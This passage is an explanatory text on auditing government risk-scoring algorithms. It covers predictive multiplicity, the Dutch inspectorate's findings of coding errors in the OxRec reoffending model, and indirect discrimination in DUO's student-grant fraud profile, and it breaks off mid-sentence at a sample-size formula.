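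Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about many people. Suppose each predicts "error" or "no error" correctly for 80% of people. They disagree about a person exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so they never disagree if they make their mistakes on the same 20% of people, but disagree on 20% + 20% = 40% if they make them on entirely different people.

When an agency selects few people, even a small rate of disagreement between models can matter a great deal. In the earlier example of an invented benefits agency, two models could each select 2,000 of the 100,000 recipients with no overlap, and both could have a hit rate of 15%. Their selections would differ for only 4% of recipients, but that 4% includes everyone either model selects for investigation.

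The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to the problem in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and several of the resulting formulas may fit almost equally well while suggesting quite different explanations. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun turned to the consequences for individuals in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). They start from a baseline model and collect all models of the same type that are at most slightly less accurate. They then calculate two measures:

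ambiguity = share of people for whom at least one of these models disagrees with the baseline

discrepancy = largest share of people on whom any single one of them disagrees with the baseline

"Predictive Multiplicity in Classification" used COMPAS data on reoffending to compare the most accurate model with others that were at most one percentage point less accurate. A single alternative model could change the prediction for 17% of people (the discrepancy). For 44%, at least one alternative gave a different prediction (the ambiguity), so their result depended on which of several nearly equivalent models someone chose.

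Finding all such models is difficult, but an auditor can find some by retraining the model with new random seeds. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as how it divides the cases or sets a neural network's initial weights. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues found that models differing only in their seed performed almost identically on ordinary test data, but sometimes very differently in stress tests, such as on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Good results on ordinary test data therefore do not show which of these models will perform well in live use. For a logistic regression, the seed usually affects only how the data are divided, so the auditor should also draw new samples of the training cases.

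A. Feder Cooper and colleagues used such resampling in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024). Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of the retrained models agree about a person. If 70 out of 100 models flag someone, that chance is about 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, not far above the 50% of a coin toss. They found that predictions for some people in common test datasets were effectively arbitrary. An auditor can report this more simply by retraining the agency's model 100 times and counting how many of the resulting lists include each selected person. Someone who appears on 98 lists was selected because of the data, while for someone who appears on 55, the agency's choice of model mattered nearly as much as anything in the file.

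Scholars disagree about whether this wrongs the person. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrariness is not in itself a moral wrong. They are concerned about its scale, when one system or several similar ones keep shutting the same people out of opportunities. In *Model Multiplicity* (2022), Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas point out that an agency with several equally accurate models can choose the one with the smallest differences between groups. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), by Shomik Jain and colleagues, is more cautious. It uses a healthcare case to show that the available models may all rank the same qualified people low, so choosing among the models leaves out many equally good ways to distribute the help.

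Creel and Hellman's argument is less reassuring for public bodies than it may seem, because a welfare recipient can't turn to another municipality the way a rejected job applicant can try another employer. If the model stays the same for years, its arbitrary choices fall on the same people every time. Çapkurt notes that the highest Dutch court for social security requires authorities to be able to explain to citizens why they received an extra check. Telling people that they were on the list but would not have been with another random seed is a poor explanation. An openly announced lottery among people with similar scores would be just as arbitrary, but the authority would be open about that, and a new draw each year would spread the burden.

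### Stable correlations without a cause

A correlation can pass every one of these tests without being causal. Suppose the link between moving house and payment errors exists because both often follow a separation. Of 10,000 recipients, 2,000 have separated from a partner. Half of them moved, and 20% have an error, whether they moved or not. Of the other 8,000, 800 moved, and 2% have an error, whether they moved or not.

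Among the 1,800 people who moved, 216 have an error (12%), against 344 of the 8,200 who stayed (about 4%). A model without a variable for separation will give movers almost three times the error risk of people who stayed. This pattern will hold next year and in other offices, do better than a random number and stay well calibrated, as long as separations keep leading to both moves and errors. Yet moving causes no errors, so a simpler change-of-address form would prevent none. The tests only show whether a pattern recurs in data already collected. To learn whether moving causes errors, someone would have to compare people who are alike in every other relevant way, or change something and see whether the errors change.

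Some tasks don't require knowing what causes the outcome. *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, contrasts deciding whether to take an umbrella with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. Predicting rain is enough to decide about the umbrella, but the rain dance is worth the money only if dancing causes rain. Choosing which files to check is like deciding about the umbrella, because a check finds an existing error whatever caused it. The correlation still has to last, and the agency still needs a lawful basis for using the variable.

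Offering help to people with high scores prevents errors only if the help addresses their cause. Knowing the cause is also useful for pure prediction, because it helps an agency judge when a correlation may end. If an agency knows that movers have more errors because of separations, it can expect trouble if the rules for separated couples change, rather than having to wait for the monthly figures to show it.

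## Re-running the model to find errors in its implementation

Stress tests show how well a formula predicts, but the program that calculates it for officials may contain mistakes. An auditor can look for them by recalculating cases herself and comparing her results with the program's, a method called re-performance. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate did this for OxRec, the probation service's model for predicting reoffending.

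### What the inspectors examined

Probation officers advise prosecutors, courts and prisons about suspects and convicted people. According to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a memo for the responsible state secretary, this advice affects decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial. Each time officers give advice, they have to enter 13 characteristics of the person, such as age, employment and drug misuse, into a program called OxRec. The program estimates the chance that the person will reoffend within one or two years, for any offence ("general reoffending") and for violent offences. Officers used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

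The program also assigns a category. For general reoffending, a two-year chance below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium and above 50% is high. For violent reoffending, the limits are 10% and 30%. The percentage and the category go into the officer's report automatically. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* counted 97 published court judgments that mention OxRec. The officers' final judgment matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases, although nobody can tell how often they would have reached the same judgment without it. Officers heard in a training podcast that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin.

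The inspectors worked from January to October 2025 and published their report on 12 February 2026. They compared the scientific papers, which gave the formula that OxRec's developers intended, with the functional design, which described what the programmers had to build, and the source code, which showed what the program calculated. The version history showed that the defects had been in the software since the probation service started using it in 2018. The inspectors also interviewed IT staff, managers, privacy officers, five probation officers and others, but these interviews are unlikely to have revealed a wrong number in the code.

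They also found that nobody in the three probation organisations had overall responsibility for the algorithms, and that the organisations had too few software tests to detect the errors. The mandatory data protection assessment was missing. (The audit also covered OxRec's status under the AI Act and its use of neighbourhood and income, which may stand in for ethnicity.)

### Three defects in the code

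Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, tested OxRec on Dutch data and published adapted formulas for the Netherlands. For general reoffending, the formula is:

chance = 1 − S^exp(c × (sum of weights − 0.039))

The sum adds up the weights for a person's characteristics, and the 0.039 makes up for a variable that the Dutch version leaves out. S and c differ between prisoners and people on probation who were not in prison. For the two-year chance, they are:

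| Group | S | c | Chance if the part in brackets is zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoners | 0.4450 | 0.8604 | 55.5% |
| Non-prisoners | 0.5612 | 0.7741 | 43.9% |

The probation service's program swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. A non-prisoner whose correct chance was 43.9% (medium) therefore got 55.5% (high), and a prisoner whose correct chance was 55.5% got 43.9%.

The program also treated prisoners who had served less than six months as non-prisoners. On its own, this would have made their scores too low. But because the program applied the prisoner formula to everyone it considered a non-prisoner, short-term prisoners ended up with the right formula after all. The published formulas make it possible to calculate which people the swap put in the wrong category, if the rest of the calculation was correct:

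| Group | Formula the program used | Correct two-year chances that led to a wrong category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoners, six months or more | Non-prisoners | 30–38% (low instead of medium) and 50–63% (medium instead of high) |
| Prisoners, under six months | Prisoners (correct) | None |
| Non-prisoners | Prisoners | 24–30% (medium instead of low) and 39–50% (high instead of medium) |

This makes it risky to repair one defect at a time. If a programmer puts the formulas back in the right place but forgets the six-month rule, the program will start applying the wrong formula to short-term prisoners. Prisoners who had served less than six months made up 76% of those in the Dutch data that Fazel and colleagues used.

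The remaining defect was a wrong number. In the calculation for general reoffending, the program gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512, while the developers had published 0.571. OxRec is a Cox regression, so with the published weight drug misuse multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^0.571, or 1.77. The program multiplied it by e^0.512, or 1.67. The ratio is:

e^(0.512 − 0.571) = e^(−0.059) ≈ 0.943

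The program's relative rate for people who misuse drugs was therefore about 6% too low. The Dutch formulas multiply the whole sum by c, which reduces the effect to about 5%. This defect alone would give a prisoner who misuses drugs a chance of 53.7% when the correct figure is 55.5%. The swapped formulas had a much larger effect, changing the rate of a typical non-prisoner by about 40%. But an error of one or two percentage points can still matter, because the training podcast suggested that officers whose own judgment was "medium" when OxRec's rating was "low" could check whether the score was only one or two points below medium.

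The formula was public throughout. The developers published the original weights in 2016, and the Dutch formulas appeared in January 2019. A defence lawyer who knew the answers the officer had entered could have recalculated a client's score with a pocket calculator and compared it with the percentage in the report. But publishing a formula doesn't ensure that the program follows it or that anyone checks.

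### The simulation of 2.9 million cases

To measure the effect of the errors, the inspectors had a computer generate every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million in total. For each combination, they calculated the chance of reoffending twice. One calculation used the correct weights and formulas, including two variables that the Dutch version omits (migration background and severe mental disorder). The other reproduced what the probation service's program did. They then converted both results into categories and counted the differences. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* gives these results:

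| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate of the chance | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate of the chance | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Largest errors | Over 15 points | About 5 points |

The effect on violent reoffending was smaller because the two formulas for it differ less. If the part in brackets is zero, they give 21.9% for prisoners and 18.3% for non-prisoners, both of which are medium risk.

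The inspectorate estimated that OxRec would have produced a different category for general reoffending in about 21% of cases. But the simulation counted combinations of characteristics rather than people, and the annex describing it mentions no weighting by how often each combination occurs. A 19-year-old man with a short sentence and a drug problem counts as much as an 80-year-old woman who has served more than two years, although probation officers see many more people like him. About 4,350 assessments a year had the wrong category if the affected combinations cover 10% of people, and about 15,200 if they cover 35%.

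Even the direction of the errors is uncertain. The inspectorate concluded that the correct category would usually have been higher. In a list of all combinations, each of the four sentence lengths that OxRec distinguishes should appear equally often, so three-quarters of the prisoners in the list would have served six months or more, and the swap made those prisoners' scores too low. In the Dutch data from 2011 and 2012, however, only 1,962 of the 9,072 prisoners had served that long. The data also included 6,329 non-prisoners, whose scores the swap made too high. If the people assessed since 2018 resembled that group, the swap may have put more of them in a category that was too high than in one that was too low.

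Logged cases would settle this. For each assessment since 2018, an auditor needs the answers the officer entered, the date, the version of the program and the score it gave. She then calculates the correct score from the same answers and counts:

share of people affected = logged cases whose category changes / all logged cases

Every combination then counts as often as it occurred in practice. She could also report the figure separately for suspects, prisoners and other convicted people. If retrieving all the cases is too much work, a random sample of 2,000 would give the share to within about two percentage points. She cannot use the logs to measure the effect of leaving out severe mental disorder, because officers had no way to enter it.

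The 21% also combines errors in the code with the effect of the two omitted variables. The inspectorate's chapter on the simulation makes this clear, but its summary links the figure only to the three software defects. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's response to parliament, likewise attributes it to the implementation defects. The inspectors could have separated the causes by rerunning the simulation with only some of the errors switched on. They would have needed to test the errors in combination as well as individually, because the six-month rule does harm only when the formulas are in the right place.

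DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time". This is a misunderstanding, because the simulation compared the program's results with those of the developers' formula, not with whether people reoffended. The formula can itself be wrong about a person.

### What correct code would leave in place

A model's code is faulty if it does not calculate what the designers intended, and its method is faulty if the intended calculation is unsuitable for the model's use. An auditor can show that the code is faulty by comparing it with the design, but to show that the method is faulty, she has to compare the design with the people and decisions the model is used for. OxRec had both problems, and correcting the three software defects would not fix the problems with its method.

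The Swedish prisoners whose data produced the weights were in prison between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch probation service also uses OxRec for people who have never been in prison and for unconvicted suspects. When Fazel and colleagues tested the original formula on 15,401 people in the Netherlands, it predicted far too much reoffending. Within two years, 44% of the Dutch prisoners had reoffended, compared with 59% of the Swedish prisoners. The researchers therefore recalibrated the formula with new values for S and c. This lowered the predictions to match the Dutch figures on average, but factors such as age and drug misuse kept the same relative importance as in Sweden.

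Fazel and colleagues considered it unnecessary to estimate new weights because the recalibrated predictions matched the observed totals. The inspectorate thinks the probation service should have retrained the model, either during the validation or with the cases it had collected since 2018. The inspectorate has the better argument, because a correct total can hide errors that cancel out, such as scores that are too high for young people and too low for older ones. Fazel and colleagues acknowledge that recalibration is unlikely to be enough if the characteristics have very different effects in the new population. Fitting the weights to Dutch data would have shown whether the effects differed that much.

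The definitions of 11 of the 13 input variables also changed. In the Swedish data, a person had a job if he was paid for at least four hours of work a month, whereas the Dutch service also counts volunteering and looking after children. For alcohol problems, the Dutch validation used an item about "drinking a lot" instead of a diagnosis. The lowest of three education categories included 48% of the Swedish prisoners but only 19% of the Dutch ones, a gap that Fazel and colleagues attribute to how the two countries defined the categories. Because of such differences, a program can apply the education weight to the wrong people even if it has no coding errors.

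The two omitted variables are harder to classify. The developers left out migration background in the Dutch version to avoid discrimination, and severe mental disorder because they had no data on it. The published Dutch formulas omit both, so a program that omits them follows its design. The inspectorate's objection is to the design. Omitting variables this way is normal when researchers calculate risks for a whole population, but it causes errors when officers assess individuals. The program assumes that nobody has a severe mental disorder, so people with psychosis, for example, get a score that is too low. (Fazel and colleagues list this variable as omitted only from the formulas for violent reoffending, so it may have had no effect on the general score.)

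For migration background, the formula gives everyone 30.75% of the original weight, which is where the 0.039 comes from, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners were immigrants. The original weight for general reoffending was negative (−0.1275), so immigrants got slightly lower scores than other people with the same characteristics. The Dutch version therefore predicts a rate of reoffending that is 7% to 8% higher for immigrants than under the original weight, and about 3% lower for everyone else. This also explains why the inspectorate concluded that OxRec had never given a correct prediction, since the original formula gives each person either the full weight or none. Measured against the published Dutch formula, the scores of short-term prisoners without a drug problem would have been correct.

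OxRec also ranked people less accurately in the Dutch study than in the original Swedish one. Its AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.68, which the inspectorate calls "limited". Some decline is common when a model moves to another country. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.71 in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (2023). Fazel and colleagues also note that field studies of rival tools found AUCs between 0.55 and 0.67. These comparisons make OxRec look fairly ordinary, but several of its developers took part in both studies, so an auditor would want an independent test as well.

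Neither AUC applies to the program that Dutch officers used, because the researchers tested the formula, not the probation service's software. Measuring the software's AUC might not have exposed its worst defect either, because the prisoner formula raises nearly every non-prisoner's score but keeps them in the same order, which leaves the AUC unchanged. A calibration check would have been more useful. About 28% of the non-prisoners in the Dutch study reoffended within two years, and the program would have given a score of about 35% to someone whose correct score was 28%. With thousands of cases, a gap of that size would be hard to miss, though the service would have had to wait two years for the outcomes.

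The inspectors also examined three tools for assessing men suspected or convicted of sexual offences and found no errors in their code. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* reports that, as far as is known, two of them, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, have not been validated on a Dutch population. It is therefore unclear whether their scores, even when calculated correctly, predict anything in the Netherlands.

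### How the government and the probation service responded

The inspectorate told the directors of the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. The inspectorate considered it logical to repair the defects as soon as possible, and to suspend OxRec if repairs would take long. The probation service corrected the swapped formulas in the autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate published its report. At the usual rate, officers would have carried out about 25,000 assessments between July and that date.

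State secretary Claudia van Bruggen defended the delay in Van Bruggen (2026), *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*. She wrote that an earlier date was not considered responsible because the pause affected many officers' daily work and required new working arrangements. That is a reasonable argument about the pause, but it does not explain why the software took months to correct. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid mentioned the repair of the swapped formulas and "some adjustments", but did not specify whether these included the six-month rule. If they did not, short-term prisoners received scores that were too low from the autumn until February. The inspectorate did not examine the repairs. The probation service has promised to verify the software fully before it uses OxRec again, and an auditor should ask to see that test.

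During the pause, officers rely on structured professional judgment, and a colleague reviews their work. The service accepted all the recommendations, including regular validation, and intends to resume using OxRec once it has made the improvements. The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

The ministry and Van Bruggen regretted the errors but said nobody can establish afterwards whether they changed the advice, because it rests on a human judgment that cannot be reconstructed. In the parliamentary answers, published as Coenradie and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)*, the state secretary also answered "no" when asked whether there were known cases of people who had demonstrably received an unjustly heavier punishment. Jessica Westerik, a director of the probation service, could not rule out that people had been released too early or received longer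 sentences, but told a television programme that she thought this very unlikely, DutchNews.nl reported. None of them cited a study of past cases, and the inspectorate had not investigated the effect on advice or sentences, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that no one was harmed.

If the service kept the officers' answers, it can recalculate every score and identify the people whose category was wrong. It could start with those who are still in prison or under supervision, whose lawyers may want to know. Nobody can work out what an officer would have advised in a particular case if the score had been different, but the service can estimate the average effect on advice by comparing cases from before and after the repair. Some non-prisoners with a correct chance between 39% and 50% were labelled "high" before the repair, while similar people were labelled "medium" afterwards. If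 officers judged the risk to be high much more often in the earlier group, the wrong label probably influenced them. This comparison would be better evidence than an impression, though still rough, since other things may have changed in the meantime.

### When there are too many inputs to list

The inspectors could list every combination because OxRec has few variables, most of which have only a few possible values. This is impossible for most machine-learning models. Rotterdam's welfare model had 315 variables, and even if each could only be yes or no, there would be about 7 × 10^94 combinations. For models like this, the auditor has to choose which cases to recalculate.

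An auditor can replay a sample of real cases. She retrieves the inputs as they were on the day of the decision, runs them through her own version of the calculation and compares the results with the stored scores. If she used today's records, she would mistake changes in people's ages or addresses for errors in the program. She should also run some cases through the agency's program twice to expose the kind of defect found in Nissewaard, where the same input gave different outcomes.

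The sample size determines what the auditor can conclude. If she finds no differences in n randomly chosen cases, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. With 300 cases that is 1%, which could still mean up to about 435 wrong scores a year in a system used 43,500 times a year. Rare groups need their own sample, because a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of missing an error that affects one case in 200.

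Real cases may never reach some parts of a program, so the auditor also makes up cases on either side of every boundary. For OxRec, she would enter the same person with a sentence just under and just over six months, and look for cases that score just below and just above 30% and 50%. Comparing the two sentence lengths would have led her to the six-month rule. For a model made of decision trees, the boundaries are the values at which each tree splits, and she can read these from the model file.

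She can also change one input at a time. If she enters the same person with and without drug misuse, the two scores let her calculate the weight that the program uses:

c × weight = ln(−ln(1 − chance with drug misuse)) − ln(−ln(1 − chance without))

This requires only black-box access, but in OxRec it could have misled her. For a non-prisoner, the right-hand side should be 0.7741 × 0.571, or about 0.442. If the swap included c, as one would expect, the faulty program used 0.8604 × 0.512, or about 0.441. The two errors almost cancel, so the effect of drug misuse looks correct even though both numbers behind it are wrong. She would find the problem by also testing a long-term prisoner, or by comparing the scores themselves with the published formula.

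The most thorough approach is an independent build, in which a second team writes its own program without looking at the agency's code and both programs run the same cases, perhaps a million of them. Auditors don't need to know the right answers beforehand, because any difference shows that at least one program is wrong or that the teams interpreted the design differently. A second version of OxRec may already exist. *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country*, a study of OxRec in Tajikistan, refers to a free online calculator, though an auditor would first have to check that it uses the Dutch values of S and c.

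Two programs can still agree because they contain the same mistake. If the functional design has the wrong weight for drug misuse, both teams will copy it, so the second team should work from the original papers. It should also start from the raw records, because if both teams receive the same prepared file, neither will notice errors made in preparing it. Such errors can easily arise in a model with hundreds of variables, for example when a program turns a blank income field into an income of zero.

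## Testing for indirect discrimination

A program that follows its design exactly can still disadvantage one group. In law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a protected group, such as people of a particular origin, without sufficient justification. A model can select people by origin even when origin is not one of its variables, because other variables can correlate with it. Agencies sometimes cite the absence of that variable as proof that their model cannot discriminate by origin.

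In an invented city, 600 of the 1,000 recipients in group A live in the north and 400 in the south. Of the 1,000 in group B, 200 live in the north and 800 in the south. A model that uses only postcodes selects 20% of people in the north and 5% in the south. It therefore selects 140 people (120 plus 20), or 14%, from group A and 80 people (40 plus 40), or 8%, from group B. Postcode is a proxy here, a neutral characteristic that correlates with a protected one. Income or education can have the same effect, and if the agency deletes the postcode and refits the model, income may become the proxy instead.

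Courts recognised this problem long before governments used risk models. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites a European ruling on Spanish pension rules that disadvantaged part-time workers. The rules did not mention sex, but more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women, so the court found indirect discrimination.

### Choosing the groups and the measure

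The auditor should choose the groups before she sees any results. If she compares twenty pairs of groups that the model treats equally, on average one will still show a "significant" difference at the 5% level. The obvious starting point is the law's list of protected characteristics. The Dutch equal treatment act does not list education, as the government pointed out in answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), so under that act a profile that singles out vocational students is a problem only if it disadvantages a protected group. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering DUO* (2024) ("reckless risk profiling") applies a broader human rights standard, which also covers discrimination by socio-economic status.

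She also has to choose a measure. TU/e's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, notes that computer scientists have developed a multitude of methods for this in the past decade. Four simple ones cover most audits of risk models:

| Measure | Calculation within each group | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | Selected people / everyone | List of selected people |
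| Hit rate | Selected people with the problem / all selected people | Results of the checks |
| False-alarm rate | Selected people without the problem / everyone without it | Results of random checks as well |
| Miss rate | Unselected people with the problem / everyone with it | Results of random checks as well |

The selection rate is usually the best place to start because it shows who bears the burden of the checks and does not depend on how well investigators work. The false-alarm rate is closer to what an innocent person would complain about, but it is much harder to measure.

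### Finding out who belongs to which group

All four measures require the auditor to know who belongs to which group, and agencies often do not record this. The GDPR restricts the processing of data on ethnicity, religion and health. The EU AI Act allows an exception where the data are strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, but Holstege and colleagues point out that it is still uncertain how this exception fits with the GDPR.

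Usually the best solution is for the national statistics office to link the agency's list of people to the population register and return only counts for each group. If that is impossible, the auditor can estimate membership from surnames or neighbourhoods, but this tends to make differences look smaller. Suppose a model selects 12% of a minority and 4% of everyone else. In one district 60% of residents belong to the minority, and in another 10%. The selection rates in the two districts are then 8.8% and 4.8%. An auditor who uses the district as a stand-in for origin will see a selection rate less than twice as high in the first district as in the second, although the minority's rate is three times that of everyone else.

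She can correct for this if she knows the minority's share in each district:

gap between groups = gap between districts / difference in the minority's share = 4 points / 0.5 = 8 points

This is the right answer (12% minus 4%), but only because the model in this example selects members of each group at the same rate in both districts. In the invented city, where the model selects by postcode, the same formula gives a gap of 36 points, while the true gap is 6 points.

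### The Dutch student-grant profile

The audit of the Dutch student-finance agency DUO used counts from a statistics office. Students who live away from their parents receive a higher grant, some €200 a month more according to DutchNews.nl (2024), and some claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to help decide whom to check. It gave each student between 0 and 180 points on the basis of three variables:

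- type of education, with more points for vocational students than for those at university;
- age, with more points for younger students;
- distance to the parents' address, with more points for students who lived close by.

A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. DUO staff then went through each region's list in order of risk and chose students for a home visit, following work instructions.

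Officials had assumed that these variables indicated misuse. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports that the Dutch data protection authority found the criteria rested on "experience and common sense". More than 350,000 students received a score, and DUO checked about 21,500 between 2013 and 2022.

Journalists exposed the pattern in 2023. In questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2023), members of parliament cited the journalists' finding that 97% of court cases about alleged misuse involved students with a migration background. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, halted use of the algorithm and commissioned the consultancy PwC to investigate. PwC had to work with estimates. The ministry then acknowledged that students with a "traditionally non-Dutch-sounding surname" and those in neighbourhoods with many migrants were more likely to get a visit (quoted in Times Higher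 Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*, 2024).

Better figures arrived in May 2024. DUO had asked Statistics Netherlands to link its files to students' and parents' countries of birth. The statistics office returned counts for 1,401 groups, rounded to the nearest ten, so nobody outside it saw an individual student's origin. The foundation Algorithm Audit then followed the students through each step of the process. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("preventing bias") gives these figures for 2014:

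| Step | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All recipients of the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| High risk according to the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visit found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Compared with students of Dutch origin, those with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely to be rated high risk, 6.2 times as likely to be selected, and 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong. The last figure compares shares of each whole group, so it is not quite a comparison of false-alarm rates. Students with two Dutch-born parents counted as Dutch even if their grandparents were migrants. If staff also singled out some students with migrant grandparents, for example because of their surnames, the real disparity was larger.

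Two of the three variables, type of education and distance from parents, acted as proxies for a non-European background. At the lowest levels of vocational education, 63.3% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. The share was about 42% among students living within a kilometre of their parents but not at the same postcode, and 11.1% among those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age had the opposite effect, because students with a non-European background were older on average and older students received fewer points, but this did not offset the other two variables.

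Most of the disparity arose when staff selected students from the group the profile had rated high-risk, so an auditor who tested only the algorithm would have missed most of it. If staff had drawn students at random from that group, 36% of those selected would have had a non-European background, but 73.9% did. Staff selected about 11.5% of the high-risk students with a non-European background and 2.3% of the others. Algorithm Audit found no indications that individual officials were prejudiced, and suggested that the work instructions may have played a part, since they excluded student houses from visits. But it did not research how the disparity arose, and it could hardly have determined anyone's motives from counts per group. Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* quotes an investigation report according to which it was already known in 2010 that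 staff mainly selected vocational students with non-Dutch-sounding names.

The result for 2019 depends on which students are compared. Overall, students with a non-European background were only 0.9 times as likely to be rated high risk, but that figure includes many whose parents' address DUO did not know and whom the profile put in a separate "unknown" category. Among students with a known risk category, the published counts imply that the profile rated about 48% of those with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 34% of all others. Staff selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin that year.

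### What the recorded misuse can and cannot prove

DUO could have defended itself with another result from the 2014 figures, which show that home visits found misuse by about 60% of the visited students with a non-European background and about 17% of the others. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of cases in the first group mostly to excessive checking. This can explain the number of cases but not the difference in hit rates, because checking more people in a group normally adds less suspicious ones, which lowers the hit rate.

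Ministerie van OCW's *Nto Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), a set of memos for the education minister, mentions two other possible explanations. The external inspectors who carried out the visits may have been biased, or students with a non-European background may have misused the grant more often. Staff may also have been better at spotting suspicious cases in one group than in the other. Inspector bias is a serious possibility, since DUO itself had noticed "a certain bias" in inspectors' reports, according to Cursor. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, but this is weak evidence that the visits were fair, because it covers only students who objected. An auditor could give new assessors a sample of visit reports, with names and origins removed, and see whether they reach the same conclusions.

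Random checks would have shown whether misuse differed between the groups. DUO had carried out some in 2014 and 2017, but they were too few for this comparison.

They were still useful for testing the profile's variables. The investigation found that the link between type of education and misuse was too weak, and the government concluded in answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2024) that education had not been a justified criterion. Distance, however, had a consistent, statistically significant link with misuse. DUO could have made the same comparison years earlier, but PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that DUO failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked.

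### The legal test and the government's response

Under EU law, an agency can justify a criterion that disadvantages a protected group if the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Preventing misuse of grants is a legitimate aim. The education criterion was not appropriate, because it hardly predicted misuse. The distance criterion might have been appropriate, but DUO would still have had to show that it was necessary, for example that random checks or existing records could not have found misuse with less harm to one group. Computable reported that the Dutch data protection authority found that the criteria had no objective justification and that DUO's processing of the data was therefore unlawful.

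The government had already accepted the main conclusion. On 1 March 2024, the minister and DUO's director-general apologised for indirect discrimination. When the figures from Statistics Netherlands were worse than PwC's estimates, officials advised the minister that they did not change the conclusion. The government later announced €61 million in compensation.

It is less clear whether DUO learned how to carry out the legal test. In a later government-wide review of personal data that could lead to discrimination, DUO had to assess whether its practices were proportionate. Erasmus Magazine's *DUO must re-examine the processing of personal data* reports that DUO did not do this because it found the task "too complex". Amnesty International also describes plans to reintroduce risk profiling.

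### Searching for disadvantaged groups without protected data

Many auditors will not be able to get counts from a statistics office. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested whether a clustering program could have found the disadvantaged students without any data on their origin. Several of the researchers work for Algorithm Audit, which offers the program for free.

The program uses each student's characteristics and an outcome, in this case whether the profile rated the student as high risk. It starts with all students in one cluster and splits them into two, grouping students with similar education, age and distance. It then splits the cluster in which the outcome varies most, and repeats this step until further splits would make the clusters too small. Because a program that searches for differences will always find some, the researchers set aside 20% of the students and used them to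 test whether the differences were real.

They left out the 34,050 students whose risk was unknown. The other 214,599 students from 2014 ended up in three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
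| Vocational students more common, often close to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The last column comes from Statistics Netherlands, and the researchers added it only afterwards to check the result. The cluster in which the program had placed the most disadvantaged students did have a high share of students with non-European backgrounds.

But the method missed a lot. According to the table, only about 35% of the students with a non-European background were in the worst cluster. An earlier run for Algorithm Audit's 2024 report produced a worst cluster of only students at the higher levels of vocational education, although the lowest levels had by far the largest share of students with a non-European background. The program also could not find the disparity in the manual selection, because the researchers had set it to examine only the risk rating. About 38% of the students the researchers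 left out had a non-European background.

A more basic problem is that the clustering, like DUO's profile, used only education, age and distance. Without the figures on origin, an auditor would have learned only that vocational students living near their parents were often rated high risk, which the profile's rules already showed. The method is more useful for a model with hundreds of variables, where nobody can tell from the rules who will score high. Even then, someone has to recognise that a cluster might coincide with a protected group. Holstege and colleagues accept that the tool cannot establish discrimination by itself and present it as a starting point for human experts.

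### How many people a comparison needs

Algorithm Audit had counts for every student, so its differences in selection rates were facts about that year rather than estimates. An auditor who has only a sample must first work out how large it needs to be. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

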